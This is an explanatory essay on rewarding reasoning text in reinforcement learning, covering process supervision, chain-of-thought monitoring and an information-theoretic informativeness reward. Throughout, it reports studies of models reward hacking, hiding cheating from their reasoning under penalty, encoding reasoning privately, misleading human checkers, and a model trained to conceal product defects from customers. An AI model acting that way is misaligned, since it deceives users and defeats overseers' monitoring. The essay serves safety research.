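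The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares, plus a small bonus for correct format. Absolute error is a poor reward for a single uncertain event, but the target here was an average over many people, so luck mattered much less. Zhu and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. When they had included it, the model calculated the expected value of each gamble and then predicted 50% for every problem.

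Training reduced the mean squared error on new problems from 0.069 to 0.015, so predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points instead of 26. A model fine-tuned to predict the shares without reasoning did just as well, so the reasoning was not necessary for good predictions.

To test whether the trained model used its reasoning, the researchers removed the final prediction from each text and gave the rest to the other version of the model.

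| Mean squared error | Reasoning by the original model | Reasoning by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model predicts | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| Trained model predicts | 0.070 | 0.015 |

The error depended almost entirely on which model had written the reasoning. This is strong evidence that the text affected the predictions, but weaker evidence that the psychological explanations were responsible, because the reasoning often built up to a prediction. If it mentioned an estimate such as "about 70%", the other model could copy the number, as in Garcia's tests on worked solutions.

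The trained model's texts mostly referred to expected value and risk aversion, and less often to loss aversion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. But their tests on artificial choices with a known cause call for caution. In one test, the artificial people cared only about how many outcomes each gamble had, and tended to prefer the gamble with fewer. The model's reward for accuracy rose towards 0.97 out of 1. Its texts referred to avoiding complexity more often than before, but this rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the mechanisms mentioned, still behind several that had played no part in the choices.

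The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which still described the task as explaining human choices. The same could happen with real people, whose actual reasons nobody knows. When the researchers replaced the choices with random numbers, the model came to predict 50% for every problem and its text became multilingual gibberish. No explanation can help predict random numbers, so readable text received no more reward than gibberish.

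Zhu and colleagues also asked 20 academics and students to compare texts the model wrote before and after training, with the predictions removed. These readers judged the trained model's explanations more reasonable in 61.5% of comparisons. The explanations had therefore become somewhat more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Is a better prediction a better theory of the person?

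Suppose a person prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $110 or nothing. They might dislike risk, or they might dislike gambles with more than one outcome. Both explanations predict the same choice. If we replace the certain $50 with an even chance of $49 or $51, a risk-averse person will still prefer it, while someone who only counts outcomes will be indifferent. Predicting more choices like the first one, however accurately, can't separate the two explanations.

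Predicting a percentage also doesn't show whether the explanation describes any particular person. If 70% of people choose a gamble, two groups may reason differently, or everyone may waver in the same way.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, uses the gambling study as a test case. Wang accepts that such a model predicts choices and proposes plausible mechanisms, but argues that an explanation has to pass a test that a model that only makes up plausible stories would fail. To support loss aversion, researchers could present the same gamble as a gain or a loss and check whether choices change as the explanation implies. Wang says they should also compare the model with one that sees the predicted choice first and then makes up a reason. Wang concedes that people's own accounts of their choices are often unreliable too, and takes this as a reason for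 more testing.

Later systems have extended the reward without settling this question. *NL2CA* (2025) extracts decision rules from text. When a chain of reasoning reaches the same decision as a person, it strengthens every rule in the chain, including any irrelevant ones. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to propose what a person is thinking. It rewards a proposal for making the person's observed actions likely and for being plausible before those actions are considered. Rewarding plausibility discourages far-fetched explanations, but it also favours ordinary motives over unusual ones that happen to be true.

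Additional evidence about a person can change which theory looks best. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), 72 people described their thinking as they chose between gambles, and a language model searched for a formula that fitted each person's choices. When the model also received their spoken comments, the best formula was of a different type for 69.4% of people and predicted held-out choices better for 59.7%. Each person made only 19 choices, so some of the changes may reflect an unstable search. Even so, the choices alone were not enough to establish how most of these people had decided.

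The system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) goes further by collecting new evidence. Its language models argue for rival theories, design experiments for which the theories predict different results, and run them on people. The system found that when people chose between options with several expert ratings, each further increase in a rating affected their choices less. The researchers registered this prediction in advance and confirmed it with new participants.

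## Should the intermediate text be rewarded too?

A psychologist can test an explanation of someone's choices with a new experiment. A trainer can also grade the explanation and make the grade part of the reward. The lender, for example, could have someone compare each note with the annual report and add a score G(z), with weight w, to the reward for the forecast:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R(y)+w\,G(z)$$

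A perfect grader would eliminate the invented lawsuits, but a real one misses some. Suppose an invented lawsuit raises the forecast's reward by 0.69, as it did for the company about to default, and is penalized 2 points if the grader catches it. The grader catches 80% of specific claims, which give a court and a date, but only 10% of vague mentions of "legal exposure". On average, the specific invention changes the reward by 0.69 − 1.60 = −0.91 and the vague one by 0.69 − 0.20 = +0.49. Training then makes the vague inventions more common and removes the specific ones, which it would also have encouraged without the grade.

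### The case for grading steps

The strongest early evidence for grading steps came from DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. For each version, people then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers.

Some versions of the model learned only from final answers, while others first imitated human-written solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a program picked one by majority vote or with one of two scorers. The outcome scorer had learned from whether solutions reached the right answer, and the step scorer had also learned from human judgements of each step. The table gives error rates as percentages.

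| Training of the writer | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then reward from outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7 | 3.4 |
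| Human solutions, then reward from step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In the first two rows, the answers are about equally good, but the reasoning from the model trained on answers alone is flawed more often. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

The reasoning figures are noisy because the human raters often disagreed. The 3.4% in the table could be anything from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or two must mark an error for it to count, so the last four rows are practically tied.

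That near-tie weakens the case for having people label the steps. The outcome scorer was trained without step labels, yet its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer in order to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. The result may not apply to the lender's forecasts, where a wrong step would often lead to a right answer.

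In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then tried step labels on a much larger scale. They collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems and used them to train a scorer based on GPT-4. When the scorer picked from many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. When it picked from 100 solutions to each question on recent science and mathematics exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

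The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using the large scorer in place of human labellers. Step labels again produced the better scorer. Lightman and colleagues showed that a step scorer is better at choosing among solutions, but they never used the scores to train the writer. A writer that trains against the scorer may start to produce different kinds of solutions.

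Uesato and colleagues also give a broader argument for grading steps, but they did not test it. Suppose an assistant's reward depends on how satisfied its users say they are at the end of a month. It could earn more by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, an action earns no extra reward for changing users' preferences later. Grading steps also favours methods that people understand, whereas an outcome reward can favour any method that works.

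### Training against a grader

Gan and colleagues found that learned step scorers can help training. *VeriGate* (2026) says such scorers improve credit assignment and speed up learning, but warns that models trained directly on their scores can exploit the scorers' systematic errors without reasoning any better.

A scorer's errors matter more on harder problems. Suppose a scorer accepts every sound solution and 5% of flawed ones. If 20% of a model's solutions are sound, 83% of those accepted are sound. If the problem is so hard that only 1% are sound, 83% of those accepted are flawed, and training reinforces whatever the flawed ones have in common. Step scorers may also make more errors on hard problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing scorers usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in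 GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

The way a program combines step scores can also create a loophole. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step scores 0.98, a 20-step solution gets 0.67 and the same work written in 5 steps gets 0.90, so a model trained on this score would learn to skip steps. Adding the scores instead would reward padding the solution with extra steps.

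Labels that come from sampled continuations measure later success rather than truth, a weakness that Jia and colleagues pointed out. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore treats this kind of labelling as training a value model. Some newer graders, such as one described in *ScalePRM* (2025), write a rationale before judging each step, but that rationale is also intermediate text and may be unsound.

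*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned graders. Each operation in a solution declares the type of result it must return, and a program checks that it did. Persuasive wording can't fool this check, but the check covers only what someone has specified.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had a model translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and rewarded every translation that compiled. But a statement that only asserts "True" also compiles, and the model learned to earn the reward with translations that didn't express the theorem.

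### The case for leaving the text alone

The main objection to grading a reasoning model's intermediate text is that people want to use that text as evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper's 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

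One argument against rewarding the reasoning is that training usually rewards answers for looking helpful and harmless, which makes them poor evidence of whether a model is misbehaving. If the reasoning isn't rewarded, training gives the model no incentive to make it look innocent. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor, a second program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious runs, can catch such cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

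Grading a model's reasoning directly could make it a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer, and Korbak and colleagues list several indirect pressures that might do the same. Training a model to write polished answers may also polish its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and lower their ratings because of it. If developers read the reasoning to find and close loopholes in their training tasks, the remaining loopholes will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users, because doing so would create pressure to make it look safe.

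The authors write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading a model's reasoning greatly improved its alignment.

Some researchers also belong to both camps. Geoffrey Irving worked on the DeepMind study and Bowen Baker on OpenAI's, and both co-wrote the 2025 paper. I don't think this is inconsistent, because the two kinds of grading penalize different things. A false equation usually spoils the solution, so a model that stops writing false equations has generally got better at mathematics. But a model can hack without writing "Let's hack", so penalizing that sentence can remove it without stopping the hack.

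### When the reward saw the reasoning by accident

Google has reported a small case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The training run wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

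If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Open cheating therefore declined much less than the 61% drop in cheating terms suggests, and total cheating probably went up.

Google also did a comparable run in which the reward was no longer computed from the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating. But this was one small run, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model trained on many tasks.

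Anthropic has disclosed several accidents of the same type in models it did release. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but mostly near the end of training. In Claude Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because it was unclear whether avoiding it was a priority.

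These disclosures don't include a clean comparison like Google's, so the effect on the models is hard to judge. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guesses that Claude models do less of their thinking in the reasoning text than OpenAI's models do. It also guesses that the accidents aren't the main cause of this difference. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where rewards apply, and habits learned there could carry over to the reasoning text.

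Such errors are easy to catch if they are common. Someone who inspects the reward's exact input in 100 random episodes has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing an error that affects 8% of episodes, but at most a 1% chance of seeing one that affects 0.01%. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

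OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, and its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially damaged monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This can be consistent with Google's result, because a reward that accidentally takes the reasoning as input may hardly depend on it, whereas Google's penalty targeted exactly what the reasoning revealed.

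### Rewarding text that a weaker checker can follow

Some researchers have looked for a reward on the text that is harder to get dishonestly. In a prover–verifier game, the model that writes a solution gets a higher reward when a weaker model can verify that the solution is correct. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way on school mathematics problems.

Their game has a small checker, a helpful writer and a sneaky writer. The checker reads a solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. The helpful writer earns a high reward for correct solutions that the checker rates highly, and the sneaky writer earns one for wrong solutions that it rates highly. After each round, the checker trains on solutions from both. If the checker gives 0.5 to a correct solution that skips three steps and 0.9 to one that shows them, the helpful writer learns to show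 the steps. If the checker starts to rely on surface features such as a confident tone, the sneaky writer soon produces wrong solutions with those features, and training on these teaches the checker to stop relying on them.

Over the rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People working under time pressure, who hadn't taken part in the training, got better at judging the helpful writer's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky writer's. So the game also produced a model that was good at misleading people. The helpful writer became more accurate, but it improved less than when it was trained only for correct answers.

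The checker learns what "correct" means from final answers, so a solution with a false step but the right answer counts as correct, and the sneaky writer gets no reward for it. In the lender's case, bad luck would also cause some good notes to be labeled as bad in the checker's training.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs neither a grader nor correct answers. It measures how informative the reasoning is about the model's own output, using the mutual information between them. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts. If attempt i has reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, its score is

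$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_k)$$

Suppose the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning. The average is about 0.144, so the score is ln(0.8/0.144), or about 1.7. The highest possible score is ln 16, about 2.8. If the model ignores its reasoning, the output is equally probable after all 16 pieces of reasoning and the score is zero. The researchers divide the score by the length of the output, cap it, and add it to the ordinary reward.

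They tested this with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a deliberate loophole. The first was the Lean translation task. In the second, the model wrote code and could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the third, a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. A second Qwen model read the reasoning and judged whether the first was cheating, and in some runs the first model was rewarded when the verdict was "genuine".

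With only the task reward, the reasoning stopped revealing the cheating on the mathematics and Lean tasks, even though no reward applied to the text itself. Rewarding the model for a good verdict made the reasoning even less revealing on all three tasks. When the researchers added the informativeness reward, the monitor stayed accurate. Cheating disappeared from the coding task, never became established in the mathematics task, and became less common in the Lean task.

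In one of the paper's examples, a problem asks how much of a small snowball is left when half of a larger one has melted. The correct answer is 1/5. Without the informativeness reward, the model reasoned its way to 1/2 but answered −50 to exploit the loophole. That answer would have scored poorly under the informativeness reward because it is hard to predict from the reasoning. With the reward, the model again reasoned its way to 1/2 but gave that as its answer, so the text matched the output, though both were wrong.

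The method can also repair reasoning after other training has damaged it. This version has no task reward, and a penalty of strength β keeps the model's outputs, given the reasoning, close to what they were. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason briefly, then applied the repair. They tested the model on 198 graduate-level science questions. In the table, coverage is a judge model's rating from 0 to 1 of whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output.

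| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.89 | 886 |
| Trained to be brief | 46% | 0.74 | 256 |
| Repaired, β = 0.05 | 47% | 0.81 | 341 |
| Repaired, β = 0.01 | 46% | 0.86 | 598 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the shorter text had apparently lost material that a monitor needed but the model didn't. Restoring it required a longer text, which takes more compute to generate.

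The most striking repair involved a customer-support model that other researchers had trained, on invented company documents, to conceal product defects and keep the concealment out of its reasoning. Before the repair, it denied a defect in 75.7% of cases. After 200 steps, it disclosed the defect every time, and a monitor's accuracy in judging its honesty rose from 72.8% to 100%. The objective does not explicitly reward honesty. The model had disclosed defects 99.3% of the time before it was trained to deceive, so the repair may have restored its earlier behavior and might not work on a model that had never been honest.

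The reward can therefore change a model's behaviour as well as its text, which is a drawback for an auditor who wants to learn what the model was like before the training. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters complied with harmful or deceptive requests 34.2% of the time before the training and 5% to 12% afterwards. It wrote that it might be in a test 11.8% of the time before the training, 7.2% after training with a weak penalty on changed outputs, and 28.1% after training with a strong one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had started to recognise tests more often or its reasoning had become more open about what it already recognised.

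### Informative text can leak the answer

A model can earn this reward by stating the answer in its reasoning (answer leakage). If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 1/2", the output is almost certain, whatever the earlier lines contain. The paper's theory allows this, because reasoning that was made up afterwards, or that includes excerpts of the output, also counts as informative.

Anwar and colleagues didn't see their models reduce the reasoning to a copy of the output. They suggest this is because language models tend strongly to reason in steps, and because the output isn't yet settled while the model writes the reasoning. I find the second reason convincing for a long program but less so for a short answer, which models often settle on early. The coverage ratings are some evidence of real reasoning, although longer texts tend to get higher ratings. A stricter version would delete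 any statement of the answer before computing the score, as Yu and colleagues did for their sufficiency reward.

Text in a private code would also score well, because the model's own probabilities determine how informative the text is. In an additional experiment, the researchers found anecdotal signs of this. They propose having a different model compute the probabilities, just as an independent reader protects against codes in activation descriptions. The model can also exploit the score itself, and training was hard to keep stable without a penalty on changed outputs.

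*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a December 2026 post on newer results, recommends making this a regular stage of training. Bakker and Anwar report that it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. They stress that it avoids training against a monitor, since no monitor is involved. It still puts direct pressure on the reasoning. Whether that is safe depends on whether large models find the leak or the code before the honest solution, and most of the experiments so far have been too small or too short to tell.

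### What happens if nobody grades the reasoning

The case for leaving the text alone depends on the text staying informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) casts doubt on this. It examines how several stages of development affect a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, and its controllability, which is how well it can change its reasoning on demand, for instance to avoid certain words.

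Models that were better at predicting ordinary text before further training could do more without writing intermediate text, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Both measures are proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. Still, both abilities limit what a monitor can safely assume. Text that shows no sign of a dangerous task is fairly good evidence that the model isn't doing the task if it can't do it without writing, but much weaker evidence if it can. Controllability carries a similar risk. OpenAI has pointed out that tests could overstate the safety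 of a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is monitoring it.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results that link better text prediction to better performance without written reasoning, and asks all leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models. Better text prediction is a basic aim of training a language model, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep the reasoning informative. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

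A ban on grading the reasoning would prevent accidents like Google's, but it wouldn't stop this trend. An outcome reward is no higher when the model writes out a step it can do internally, and if developers also penalize length, as in the training for brevity, leaving the step out increases the reward.
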